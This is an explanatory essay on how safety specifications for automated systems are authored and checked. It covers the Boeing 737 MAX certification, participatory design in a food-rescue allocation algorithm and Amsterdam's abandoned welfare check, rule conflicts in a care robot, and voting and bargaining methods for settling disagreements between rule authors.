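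Governments have said they want this role for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), 27 countries and the EU announced there that they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in early 2025. The paper recommends setting them through deliberation among many stakeholders. More than two years after Seoul, Anterola and colleagues were still calling for common minimum thresholds.

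### Approval without authorship

A regulator can also approve a specification that it had little part in writing. A well-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

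Boeing's safety assessment relied on the domain assumption that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) gives the assumed response time as four seconds. The general idea came from guidance by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Boeing decided that the assumption held for MCAS. The FAA certified the aircraft, but an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate.

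Boeing had evidence against the assumption in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the aircraft but not the alarms that a failed sensor sets off at the same time. Pilots on the two flights had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several warnings at once.

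The fault was in W, as at Warsaw, but here the regulator had helped write it. The regulator supplied a general assumption, the developer applied it to a system for which it was false, and the regulator's approval made the result look independently checked. An FAA engineer might have uncovered the problem by asking to see the test behind "four seconds".

### What public authors do well and badly

Public bodies have a better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk strangers should bear, because voters can remove a legislature and a court can overturn a regulator's decision. A cyclist has no such power over Waymo or Boeing. Public rules also make certificates comparable. Every lane-keeping system approved under the UN regulation has to handle the same 11.8-metre gap, but a buyer comparing two AI companies' frameworks may find that they don't cover the same dangers.

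A mistake in a shared rule also affects everyone who follows the rule, and public bodies correct mistakes slowly. AI companies can rewrite their frameworks within months, while the EU took years to produce its requirements, and the standards for meeting them were then late. Slow correction is less of a problem for rules about braking distances, which are fairly stable because they depend on physics, than for a list of dangerous AI abilities.

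The reliance on industry is harder to fix, because companies often hold the data and employ the people who understand it. Car makers commented on the UN's thresholds, Mobileye supplied the starting point for IEEE 2846, and Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did. Keeping companies out would produce worse specifications, but a regulator can let them propose numbers and have someone else test those numbers. Olleja and colleagues did roughly this for the UN's driver models, using existing recordings and open-source simulation software. Their test came after the models had become part of the regulation, but it could have been done before the vote.

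### When a certificate cites a standard

Suppose a certificate for a driverless shuttle reads "formally verified against IEEE 2846". The name of a respected standards body makes this sound complete, but a reader still needs to find out several things:

- **The edition and the clauses.** A 2026 amendment to IEEE 2846 added situations and road users. A proof against the 2022 text may leave them out.
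- **The numbers.** If the standard contains only symbols, the certificate should give the values, who chose them and on what evidence. For the shuttle, the top speed it assumes for a pedestrian matters more than the name of the standard.
- **The conditions.** The cut-in rule in the UN regulation applies only when the other car keeps its speed. The reader should ask how often such conditions fail where the system will operate.
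- **The exclusions.** IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors, so a shuttle that fails to see a pedestrian could still conform to it.
- **The formal version.** Most standards are in ordinary language. Somebody turned the text into logic before proving anything, and that person made choices too, as the programmers who coded the speed limit did.
- **The legal status.** A European standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference is in the *Official Journal*, and only for the requirements it covers. A draft gives none.
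- **The voters.** A list of the organisations that approved the text shows whose knowledge probably went into it. If nobody on the list will ride in the shuttle or walk in front of it, the buyer should ask those people before relying on the certificate.

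## Specifications written with the people affected

Software researchers have studied for more than forty years whether involving users in building a system helps. It usually does, though often not by much. Most of this research measures how people feel about the finished system. It covers users, typically employees with a new office system, so it provides little evidence about people who are affected by a system they never operate, such as patients on a monitored ward.

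### How much involving users helps

Bano and Zowghi (2014) reviewed 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012 in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*. In the abstract, they count 52 studies that found user involvement made a positive contribution to system success, 12 that found a negative one and 23 that were uncertain, but the figures in the body of the paper are 59, 7 and 21. The positive share is therefore about 60 or 68 per cent, compared with just over a third in two older reviews that covered 1959 to 1992.

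Three analyses pooled earlier studies to estimate how much user participation helps. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, pooled 82 studies and judged participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with more benefit for people's attitudes and behaviour than for productivity. Hwang and Thorn (1999), in *The effect of user engagement on system success*, pooled 25 studies and found a moderate correlation between participation and four measures of success, including the quality of the system. Schermann and Merz (2018), in *User participation in information systems projects*, carried out the largest analysis, which drew on 226 studies of 42,330 projects, and concluded that participation is necessary for better results but does not ensure them.

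These are mostly correlations, and a well-run project may both consult its users and do everything else better. Bano and Zowghi found that researchers most often measure success by user satisfaction, because the financial return on a system is hard to calculate. People may well be more satisfied with something they helped to make, even if it has the same faults. Someone commissioning a verified system needs to know whether the requirement (R) and the domain assumptions (W) are right, and satisfaction is weak evidence of that.

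Evidence about the requirements themselves is thinner. Twenty of Bano and Zowghi's 87 studies reported that developers understood users' requirements better. Kujala (*Effective user involvement in product development*, 2008) used seven case studies to develop a method for analysing users' needs early in a project, then tried it in two industrial cases. In interviews and a questionnaire, people there rated the resulting requirements as better than their company's average. El Emam and colleagues found that when a project was very uncertain, user participation protected the quality of the requirements service, meaning the help that requirements staff gave to the project. They found no such effect on the quality of requirements documents, such as specifications.

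Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues, in *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects*, followed 29 commercial projects and found that teams with a user representative had more difficulties with both the work and the product. The representatives may have asked for changes late, or they may have noticed the kinds of faults that other teams shipped unnoticed.

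### Being consulted and deciding

These studies use "involvement" to mean very different amounts of power. In the 1980s, Blake Ives and Margrethe Olson proposed a scale of involvement, which Bano and Zowghi quote. The right-hand column applies it to the hospital's monitoring system.

| Level | What users can do | An example with patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; they are unwilling or nobody invites them | Engineers and nurses write the rules |
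| Symbolic | Give input that the developers ignore | The hospital surveys patients and files the answers |
| Advice | Answer interviews or questionnaires | Patients describe what they wait for, and engineers decide what to do about it |
| Weak control | Sign off each stage | A patient panel can refuse to approve the draft rules |
| Doing | Work as members of the design team | A former patient helps to draft the rules |
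| Strong control | Pay for the system, or answer for its results | A patients' organisation commissions the system |

A hospital could truthfully say that it "involved patients" at any level below the first. When a specification is being written, patients who advise supply content, and patients with weak control approve it. Their approval is worth little if the panel sees only a page of temporal logic.

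Bano and Zowghi found no agreed answer on the right level of involvement. *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) describes an experiment on how much better the results are when people influence decisions than when developers merely hear them. Users who could influence the outcome reportedly gained most in involvement, attitude and performance. Users who could only voice opinions gained more in involvement and attitude than users with no say, but not significantly more in performance. These findings need independent confirmation before anyone bases a decision on them, because Retraction Watch reports that an investigation later found James Hunton guilty of research misconduct, and journals have retracted more than two dozen of his papers.

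AI developers have adopted participatory methods without agreeing on what participation means. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes current practice as so varied that it lacks "a shared ethos or set of principles". If a specification is called "participatory", a buyer should therefore ask who could change a rule and who could block one.

### A food charity's algorithm

In one project, the participants had real power over the rules. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They tended to remember the organisations they had chosen recently, and 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations.

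The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on very long drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building one with the people concerned. It worked like this:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate where an organisation's clients live, and the number of weeks since its last donation.
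2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and picked which one should get a donation. Software then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write a scoring rule themselves, by giving points to each factor.
4. The researchers showed participants both models, without revealing which was which, along with the cases where they disagreed. Participants kept the one that better represented their beliefs.
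5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings in a weighted vote.
6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with the views of each group of participants, and makes the final choice.

In most of the models the score of an organisation is a simple sum:

u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is the value of one factor and each β is the weight that the participant gives it. None of the participants had a background in programming, and none had to write this formula, but each ended up with a precise rule.

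The group consisted of three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting as one a couple who took part together) and six donors. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The staff got the largest share because they knew the whole operation. Only three employees shared that 46 per cent, so each had about five times the voting weight of a person from a recipient organisation.

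Lee and colleagues then replayed 1,760 past donations to compare the algorithm with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 if all get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations that reached the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
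| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but that doesn't show that participation was the cause. Lee and colleagues compared it with overworked dispatchers, not with an algorithm written by a developer alone. Choosing recipients at random brought the inequality figure down to 32, so almost any method that didn't depend on a dispatcher's memory would have spread the food more evenly. Participation may well have helped the algorithm combine fairness with short drives, but only a comparison with a developer's version could show it. A replay also can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

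The participants' clearest contribution was to correct the charity staff's belief that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee said that "you end up hearing from the people who care". If a developer had written the staff's belief into W, it would have been assumed true in any proof.

The researchers decided part of the specification themselves by choosing its factors. They picked those that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. Stakeholders had also mentioned how fast an organisation can hand out food, but the researchers did not make this a separate factor, so participants could not give it any weight.

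### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam took great care in developing a welfare algorithm, Smart Check, and still ended up with a system it could not use. Earlier Dutch algorithms for detecting benefit fraud had harmed innocent people, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, and the city wanted to avoid repeating this. The city intended Smart Check to help staff decide which new applications for welfare benefits to investigate.

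The city followed the emerging advice on responsible AI and spent a great deal of time and money, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists three assessments, covering data protection, human rights and ethics. The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work, participation and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm".

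That phrase could describe almost any level of the scale above. It does not show whether the council supported the plan, which of its comments changed the model, or whether it could have stopped the project. A useful record would list each comment with the city's response.

Amsterdam then ran a pilot on live applications and found that the model was still neither fair nor effective. The city abandoned the project, which the register lists as ending in September 2023. In response to a public records request, it later released several versions of the model and data on the model's assessments of real applicants. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw used this material for their 2025 investigation.

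Neither the consultation nor the three assessments had shown that the model would work. A citizen council can explain what an unjustified investigation does to a family, or point out that a missing document often has an innocent explanation, but it cannot predict how often a statistical model will flag the wrong people. Somebody had to measure that, and the city deserves credit for running the test and accepting the result, especially after spending so much.

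### Who turns up

Participants are rarely typical of the people affected. Everyone in the food project was white except one Asian participant. Of the 16 who answered a survey about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. They had volunteered in reply to an email from the charity. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought they knew too little about how deliveries worked. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

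How much this matters depends on what the participants are asked to do. One well-placed person is enough to find a false assumption. The San Francisco parent who couldn't get a child up the hill in the rain, however unusual, disproved the idea that every family can reach every school. But if a group decides how many extra miles are worth a fairer distribution, a different group could reasonably give a different answer. A small panel of volunteers can therefore do a good job of checking W, but a developer should not present the panel's preferences as those of the public.

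Leaving people out and guessing what they want is no safer. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which researchers asked people about AI in welfare decisions. Those who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses. Shelter staff know their clients far better than the general public does, but they are still guessing. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities and to look for ways to include the clients.

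### The time it takes

Only 15 of the 23 participants in the food project completed all the individual sessions. The others left because their schedules or jobs changed. All three employees finished, but only two of the six donors did. Each session took an hour or more, and the researchers paid participants $10 an hour. Thirteen people also answered another 50 to 100 questions. The final algorithm still included models of those who left early, built from their first session alone.

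Helping to write a specification is a lot to ask of a patient who is seriously ill or a parent with two jobs. In Bano and Zowghi's review, the obstacle that studies mentioned most often was users' lack of motivation. Paying participants more would help, and so would asking less of them. A patient can say that a nurse who arrives but isn't allowed to start treatment is no use, without sitting through a discussion of sensor timing. It is probably best to spend participants' time on a few concrete cases, chosen because two drafts of the specification treat them differently.

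Some people will contribute much less than others, which is acceptable if the record shows this accurately. For example, a certificate should not list a patient who attended one meeting as an author of the whole specification.

### Consultation as cover

A developer who has already decided on the specification can still hold a workshop and describe the result as the community's choice. Ives and Olson call this level of involvement "symbolic". Such a workshop may be worse than no consultation, since people who later object will be told that they had their say.

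The food project offers a partial remedy. Its dispatchers can see how each group ranked every suggested recipient, so they know when they are overruling the volunteers. One volunteer found that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less. The charity's decision to show her those figures suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

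For a written specification, the equivalent is a list of each request participants made, with the rule that resulted or the developer's reason for refusing it. An outsider can check such a list fairly quickly, and would easily notice if the developer had accepted every request about the colour of the screen and none about who gets investigated.

### People who do not know yet what they want

Few people have a settled view on how to weigh poverty against driving time. One volunteer in the food project sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and realised only when writing a rule that size should not matter. The method of asking also changed the answers. When one employee compared pairs of recipients, she thought of daily operations and stressed travel time, but the rule she wrote put more weight on income and poverty. She eventually chose the model based on the comparisons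 because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

Most participants seem to have worked out their views as they went along, much as a committee does when it drafts a policy, so an answer that depends on the form of the question does not necessarily mean there was no real preference to find. Using both methods helped because each exposed problems with the other that a developer using only one would have had no way to notice. For one volunteer, the model trained on comparisons predicted only 56 per cent of 50 new choices, little better than tossing a coin, while the volunteer's own rule predicted 80 per cent. For most of the others, the trained model did better.

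Experts also have difficulty stating their requirements in advance. Lutz and Mikulski found that spacecraft engineers went on discovering requirements after launch. Participants should still have a say, as engineers do, but their early preferences should count as drafts that they can revise after seeing how the system acts on them.

### People who want no system

All of these methods are ways to decide what a system should do, on the assumption that there will be one. Some people would rather it didn't exist. In the study that the Max Planck Society describes, a hypothetical right to appeal against the AI's decisions raised benefit recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Changing S would probably not satisfy someone with that view.

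Developers tend to mishandle the objection that a system should not be built, because their forms have no place for it. If a participant in a workshop on fairness measures says "don't build it", the developers will probably record a concern about fairness. The obvious remedy is to ask people whether they want the system before anyone writes a specification, and to include someone in the discussion who can cancel it.

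The people affected need not always have a veto. Taxpayers have an interest in preventing fraud, and so do honest claimants if fraud drains the budget. Cancelling an algorithm leaves the existing method in place, and caseworkers can be biased too. A city council may reasonably go ahead over the objections of benefit recipients, but it should then say openly that it overruled them, and it shouldn't cite their help with the details as consent.

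### ARIA's £3.4 million

In October 2024, early in its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA called for proposals on these questions. It offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. The questions included which tools would best let representative groups deliberate about safety specifications, and how to combine the goals of people whose differences cannot be reconciled. ARIA cited the food project as an example of such work.

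The call also mentions "societal risk curves", which engineers already use for nuclear power and aviation. These curves plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A community might accept an accident every ten years that kills one person, but not an accident every thousand years that kills a hundred, although both average one death a decade. A specification that limits only the average would not distinguish between these risks, so somebody has to ask the community which ones it would accept.

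ARIA chose six teams:

- Markus Brill at the University of Warwick works on combining people's safety preferences.
- Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that come out of public deliberation.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe at the Meaning Alignment Institute aim for better formal models of society.
- Cullen O'Keefe at the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law.
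- Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations studies how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves.
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, work on verifying safety while protecting privacy.

The first two are closest to the problem of involving affected people.

ARIA's stated test of success is whether a project can "shape the design and deployment of Safeguarded AI systems" during and after the programme. The result may be a mathematical theory, an algorithm, a decision-making process that an organisation can legally adopt, or a philosophical or strategic insight. This is a sensible test for a research funder, because a procedure has to be used to help anyone. But it measures influence on the technology, so a team could pass by persuading engineers to adopt a voting rule that no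 patient or claimant had tried. ARIA left the evaluation of effects on society to a second phase, with another £1 million.

The test also makes the teams depend on decisions elsewhere in the programme. ARIA had hoped that the organisation it funded to develop the AI would write some of these decision-making processes into its bylaws. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the funding round for specialised AI systems, which appears to have removed the expected first adopter, although other developers could still use the processes.

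### From a participant's wish to a proof

There seem to be very few published cases in which a system was formally proved to meet requirements that came from the people it affects. The food project produced precise rules but no proof, and Amsterdam tested its model statistically. Rules for care robots come closer, since people from several professions have helped to write them and software has checked them for conflicts, but these contributors were professionals rather than the people receiving care.

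The gap is probably due more to separate research communities than to mathematics, because some things that participants want are easy to prove. Lee and colleagues report that all their participants gave priority to areas with more poverty. Suppose the charity wanted a guarantee based on this: if the poverty rate for one organisation rises and nothing else changes, that organisation never moves down the list. The argument is short:

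1. Every participant's model gives poverty a weight of zero or more, so the organisation's score in each model rises or stays the same.
2. The other organisations' scores do not change, so in each ranking it keeps its place or moves up.
3. The vote gives more points for higher places. The organisation therefore gets at least as many points as before, and no other organisation gets more than before.

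Its place in the final list cannot get worse. A computer could quickly check this for all 23 models, and a food pantry's director could understand the guarantee without seeing the proof.

The proof would still depend on W. The algorithm uses the neighbourhood's poverty rate as a proxy for the need of an organisation's clients. One food pantry in the project served 500 people a month from an area where the poverty rate was 5 per cent. People who rely on a food pantry may be poor wherever they live, but the algorithm would treat them as if few of them were poor. Nobody had contact details for the pantry's clients, who could have pointed this out.

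## Settling conflicts between authors in one set of rules

A care robot may need rules from a lawyer, an ethicist, a nurse and the person it looks after. Each can write a sensible rule that conflicts with someone else's. Software can find many of these conflicts before anyone builds the robot, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority. Voting on the rules one at a time can produce a set that contradicts itself, even when each voter's choices are consistent.

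### From principles to rules

Researchers mainly at the universities of York and Toronto have developed a process for writing what they call SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe five stages:

1. List what the system can sense and do.
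2. Turn general principles into rules about those abilities, together with stakeholders such as lawyers, ethicists, regulators and users.
3. Check the rules for conflicts, gaps and other faults.
4. Build the rules into the system.
5. Verify that the system follows them.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team cannot solve the problem, it should cancel the system. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome, even when it happens because stakeholders could not agree.

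Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its two tasks, which are helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire.

In the first stage, the team lists abilities such as detecting a person on the floor. Some abilities are there only because of a principle. Respect for autonomy, for instance, led to a check on whether the person agrees to a call. In the second stage, the authors replace each principle with something the robot can detect. "Autonomy" is too vague to program, so they use the person's assent as a stand-in. They then write rules in a restricted language that stays close to English, with "when", "then" and "unless". Two of the rules are:

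- **R2:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- **R3:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Suppose that the resident falls and refuses a call, and that the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

| Minute | Event | What the rules require |
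|---|---|---|
| 0 | The resident falls and refuses a call | R3: no call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2: a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | R2's deadline passes | The robot has broken R2, unless it broke R3 by calling |
| 4 | R3's ban ends | A call is now allowed, but too late for R2 |

If the alarm sounds t minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minute t and minute t + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if t + 2 ≤ 4, that is, if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. Someone thinking about fires could approve R2, and someone thinking about autonomy could approve R3, without either noticing the conflict.

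The other fault can occur even when there is no smoke. An unconscious person cannot assent, so for four minutes R3 forbids the robot from calling for help, and no rule requires it to call afterwards. The checking software can find this fault if somebody has written down the robot's purpose, which includes getting help for an unresponsive person.

Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults with a new version of R3:

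- **R3′:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent. In that case, do not call for one minute.

The robot now has to detect whether someone is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and analysing the reaction. This adds a domain assumption, because a person who groans after a stroke may seem responsive but be unable to ask for help.

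The shorter ban leaves the robot time to call after a smoke alarm, except in one case. If the robot has already waited 90 seconds after the alarm when the resident falls and refuses a call, the ban covers the last 30 seconds that R2 allows for calling, so the robot can't follow both rules. Calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this conflict, but R2 doesn't require that.

### What the repair changes for the resident

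The repair also protects a refusal for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. After that minute, the rules neither require nor forbid a call. A resident who often slips and gets up again may care a lot about the three lost minutes, while a doctor may think even one minute is too long.

A ban of one minute and fifty seconds would also have removed the clash in the table, as would a rule that a fire overrides a refusal, which would keep the full four minutes after an ordinary fall. Calinescu and colleagues offer their shorter ban only as one possible solution to an illustrative problem. In a real project, somebody would have to approve the choice, and the people who will live with the robot have the best claim to be asked.

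In the paper's account of the fourth stage, software called a guardrail blocks calls after a refusal unless a higher-priority event, such as a smoke alarm, occurs. But the written rules don't include this priority, and if the robot has it, the ban did not need to be shortened. A verifier working from R3′ alone would also report a violation when the robot used the priority. Adding another "unless" to R3′ would not easily solve this, because the language evaluates such conditions at the moment of the fall, and the alarm may sound later. The authors would have to state the priority separately and make sure that the verifier includes it.

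Verification in the fifth stage can catch a different kind of mistake. In the paper's example, engineers have let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software returns a counterexample to R3 in which the resident falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot abandons the task after three minutes and calls for help after five. The engineers can fix this without asking anyone about values, because everyone has already agreed on the four-minute limit.

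### How well the software finds faults

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method for the third stage, and a tool for it called LEGOS-SLEEC. The tool translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether particular sequences of events are possible. To find a conflict, it looks for a situation in which the system has broken no rule so far but must break one next. To find a gap, it takes a concern that somebody has written down, such as a robot opening the curtains on an undressed patient, and looks for a way this could happen while the system obeys every rule.

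Eight stakeholders tried it on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress and a drone that looks for tree diseases. They were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, so the table shows what they had missed.

| Kind of fault | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between rules | 20 | 0 |
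| Gap that allows a stated concern | 38 | 6 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Rules that block the system's purpose | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 6 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract reports 62 issues and a later paper on the tool reports 40, so the total is uncertain. But the 20 conflicts that remained after a manual review are good evidence that people need help finding them. Each conflict arose only under two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the rules mentioned, and the software took less than a minute per system.

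Judging the gaps took more thought because it raised questions about values that a solver cannot answer, such as whether it is bad for a patient to be able to disconnect a health sensor. The software also finds gaps only for concerns that somebody has raised. All eight stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although they had not developed the method, and none took part as a patient or resident. They said they wanted more help resolving the issues. Three-fifths of their repairs added a new rule, which could cause new conflicts, so a team has to run the checks again after each round.

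A diagnosis of a conflict is useful only if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed more than 80 per cent of the sensor values from the tool's conflict reports because they were irrelevant. Four people tried both versions and were quicker with the new one, but they used the two versions on different cases, and the new one also had autocomplete. A companion tool, SLEEC-LLM, uses a language model to explain such reports.

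### Knowledge that the rules leave out

Solvers miss conflicts that depend on what words mean. Suppose that when a device's battery is low, one rule requires it to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees the conflict at once, but a solver treats muting and warning as unrelated actions.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) presents RAINCOAT, a method in which a language model suggests how the terms in the rules are related, for example that two actions cannot happen together. Stakeholders accept or reject each suggestion, and the solver then checks the rules again.

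For the same nine systems, the model suggested 103 relations. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged them, and a majority accepted 53. With these relations, the software found 13 new faults, none spurious. Seven were redundant rules, and six were rules that the system could never follow without breaking something. N-Check had found no faults of the second kind. The model was wrong about half the time, and a wrong relation could make the solver report a conflict that does not exist, so human review is essential. It took only 4 to 30 minutes per system.

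A second experiment compared ways of writing the rules. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for a lung-disease app without any guidance, and the software found no conflicts or redundancies. A lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, using the guided method but no software checks, and their rules contained 36 such faults. The unguided rules look better only because they covered fewer of the system's abilities. The pairs then swapped systems and used the full method. They finished with 26 and 28 rules and no remaining faults, but this took at least twice as long as the guided method alone. With only two pairs and two systems, the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the people. Still, the absence of conflicts should not reassure a buyer too much, because the list may just be short.

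### Why voting rule by rule can fail

Once the authors know where they disagree, they might vote on each statement separately. For example, a nurse, a resident and a lawyer could do this for the care robot.

| | A fall is an emergency | If it is, the robot must call | The robot must call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

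Each person's answers are consistent. The resident thinks emergencies require a call but doesn't regard a fall as an emergency. The lawyer regards a fall as an emergency but thinks the robot need not call, perhaps because it should ask first. The majority's answers contradict each other, because the first two imply that the robot must call after a fall and the third is that it need not. An engineer could not build a robot that satisfied all three answers.

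Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then proved that it is not peculiar to majority voting. They set three conditions for a method of combining people's judgments:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
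- **Anonymity:** the result does not depend on who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the method treats all statements alike, so if exactly the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither.

Their theorem applies when two or more people judge at least two basic statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. No method that meets the three conditions can guarantee group judgments that cover every statement, never contradict each other and include everything that follows from them.

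The robot example shows why. Let E mean that a fall is an emergency and C that the robot must call. Each of these three statements has exactly two supporters:

E, E → C, ¬C

The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must give all three statements the same verdict.

1. If it accepts all three, E and E → C together imply C, which contradicts ¬C.
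2. If it rejects all three, it must accept their opposites, because it has to answer every question. In this logic, the opposite of E → C is "E and not C", which contradicts the opposites of the other two.

No other threshold or formula can solve the problem if it treats all the people alike and all the statements alike. A different logic is unlikely to solve it either. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes how Dietrich later extended the theory to a general framework covering many logics. The paper itself covers judgments in modal logic, which can express words such as "must" and "may".

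### Giving up one of the conditions

A group that wants a consistent answer therefore has to give something up. One option is to vote only on the premises. The nurse, the resident and the lawyer would vote on E and E → C, and derive from the result that the robot must call. This abandons systematicity, because the group no longer votes on C.

Deciding the premises first can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two supporters, so a majority vote on each one commits them to the sacrifice. People may also disagree about what counts as a premise. A resident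 who is sure that the robot should not call may treat that as a premise and reason backwards from it.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their views. If the resident falsely denies that emergencies require a call, that premise loses two votes to one and the robot no longer has to call. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) warns that such opportunities may be unavoidable in practice when a group decides three or more connected issues. Whether people take them depends on how much they know about the other votes and how much they care about being truthful.

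Giving one person the final say abandons anonymity, but it can be reasonable when the decision mainly concerns that person. The resident has a strong claim to decide what a refusal means after a fall in their own home, though a weaker claim when a fire could spread to the neighbours.

Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce agreement. List and Pettit cite a result that majority voting in a group with an odd number of members is consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The nurse, the resident and the lawyer cannot line up this way, because each of them is alone on one statement and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. They might be able to if discussion led them to see the question as a single scale from caution to independence.

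Finally, the group can leave some questions unanswered. With k statements, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes prevents contradictions. For three statements this is more than two-thirds, so all three people would have to agree, and here they aren't unanimous on any statement. A robot that finds someone on the floor must still either call or not call, so the outcome depends on the default the engineers chose.

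### Bargaining over the rules

Voting on separate statements ignores how much each person cares about them. Bargaining accounts for this and lets people trade one point for another. ARIA's call for proposals on safety specifications lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among its open problems.

The best-known solution, which John Nash published in 1950, chooses the option with the highest product of everyone's gains. A gain is how much better off a person is than if the talks failed. Suppose that without an agreement there is no robot, and that the resident and the nurse rate three options like this:

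| After a refusal | Resident's gain | Nurse's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency call for one minute | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| No emergency call for four minutes, but the robot phones a neighbour at once | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| No call to anyone for four minutes | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The solution is the second option, a compromise that would never have come up in a vote on the length of the ban.

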